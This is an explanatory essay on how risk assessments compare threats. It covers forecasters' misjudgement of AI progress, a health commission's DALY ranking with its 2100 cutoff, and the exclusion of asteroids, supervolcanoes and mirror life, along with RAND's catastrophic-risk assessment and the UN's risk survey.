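In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the predictions whose dates had passed. On four tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and experts 24.6%. One test was gold-medal performance in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, which systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance of that happening by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts at 8.6%.

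Across all the subjects the check covered, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and people who predicted the near future well were no more likely than others to give a high or a low probability of extinction. The check therefore doesn't support the conclusion that the experts were also right about extinction. Someone can underestimate how quickly AI will learn mathematics and still be right that it won't kill everyone.

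But the superforecasters' error does weaken their lowest estimates. If they gave 0.38% partly because they believed very capable AI was many decades away, they should raise the figure now that it looks closer. A health commission that uses four-year-old judgements about AI beside last year's data on obesity should at least say when those judgements were made. Over four years, obesity rates change by a percentage point or so, but forecasters could have good reason to double or halve their estimate of the danger from AI.

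### After 2100, and before

The Commission counts losses only up to 2100, which excludes the later centuries that make up nearly all of the loss in Bostrom's calculation. This limit is reasonable for a health ministry, which cannot model disease in the year 3000, but it leaves out the main reason for thinking that extinction is worse than a very large number of deaths.

A standard DALY count for extinction in 2050 would include the deaths of everyone then alive, but it would also leave out the people who would otherwise have been born by 2100. DALYs measure health that existing people lose, and someone who is never born has no health to lose. If 100 million people would otherwise have been born each year, the count would omit five billion lives.

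The same limit also leaves out later losses from some slow harms. Europa Press notes that losses from climate change would continue to grow after 2100 if emissions did not fall sharply. Even obesity might count for more over a longer period. Its 23.1 billion DALYs come to about 308 million a year, nearly 4% of the 8.2 billion years of life that the world's population lives through annually. If that loss lasted forever, it would outweigh a 3% chance of extinction by 2100 over a period of any length. Few people expect it to last, since effective drugs already exist.

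### Threats that never reached the list

The Commission's requirement for enough data didn't exclude AI, because expert judgement could stand in for records. According to Infobae, asteroids and supervolcanoes failed on other conditions, namely probability and the scope for intervention.

The decision about asteroids is easy to defend on grounds of probability. The higher of Kent's two estimates is 82 expected deaths a year. At 40 healthy years lost per death, that is about 250,000 DALYs by 2100, or about one four-thousandth of the threshold. Limited scope for intervention is a less convincing reason, since NASA has already found most of the largest asteroids and changed the orbit of a small one. Supervolcanoes are much harder to do anything about, although people could prepare for the loss of harvests that would follow an eruption.

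Mirror life is a more difficult case. The term means organisms made of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and recommended that nobody create them. No such organism exists, so nobody can count its victims or estimate how often it escapes from laboratories.

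Mirror life would fail the Commission's data requirement if it were applied literally. The Commission could accept forecasts instead, as it did for AI, but someone would first have to ask forecasters about mirror life. The tournament took place more than two years before the warning in *Science*, and its participants concentrated on dangers that were already well known. A new danger can be added to the list on the basis of expert judgement, but only after enough experts have taken it seriously to produce a number.

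### Two other official methods

The American government asked a narrower question. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Department of Homeland Security to assess threats over the next 30 years that could cause human extinction or set civilisation back worldwide. The assessment, carried out by the research organisation RAND (2024), covered six hazards: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, rapid and severe climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes.

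That assessment could not have included obesity, smoking or poor schooling, however many people they harm, because the law covers events that threaten civilisation. Asteroids and supervolcanoes qualified, despite their very low probability, because of how bad they could be. RAND described each hazard's likelihood, its consequences and the quality of the evidence, and did not convert them all into one unit. That avoids the false precision of a single score, but it gives officials no direct way to compare a pandemic with an asteroid, or either of them with a chronic disease.

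The United Nations' *Global Risk Report 2026* uses an opinion survey. For the first edition, published in 2025, the UN asked more than 1,100 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society how important each of 28 risks was and how well prepared international institutions were to deal with it. Misinformation came out as one of the world's greatest vulnerabilities.

A survey like this can include harms that nobody knows how to measure in DALYs, such as the loss of trust in elections. It also favors dangers that respondents meet in their own work. A diplomat sees misinformation every week and has never seen a supervolcano erupt. Both dangers may deserve attention, but the diplomat's answer is evidence of concern and should not be read as a probability or an expected loss.

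An assessment's results depend heavily on its rules for which threats to include. Asteroids are one of six subjects in RAND's assessment and are absent from the Commission's 17, even though the two groups could agree completely about how often an asteroid hits the Earth. Obesity has the largest score in the Commission's assessment and is absent from RAND's. An official who wanted to know whether extinction risks get too little weight could find support for either answer by choosing which assessment to read, without disputing any of its estimates.
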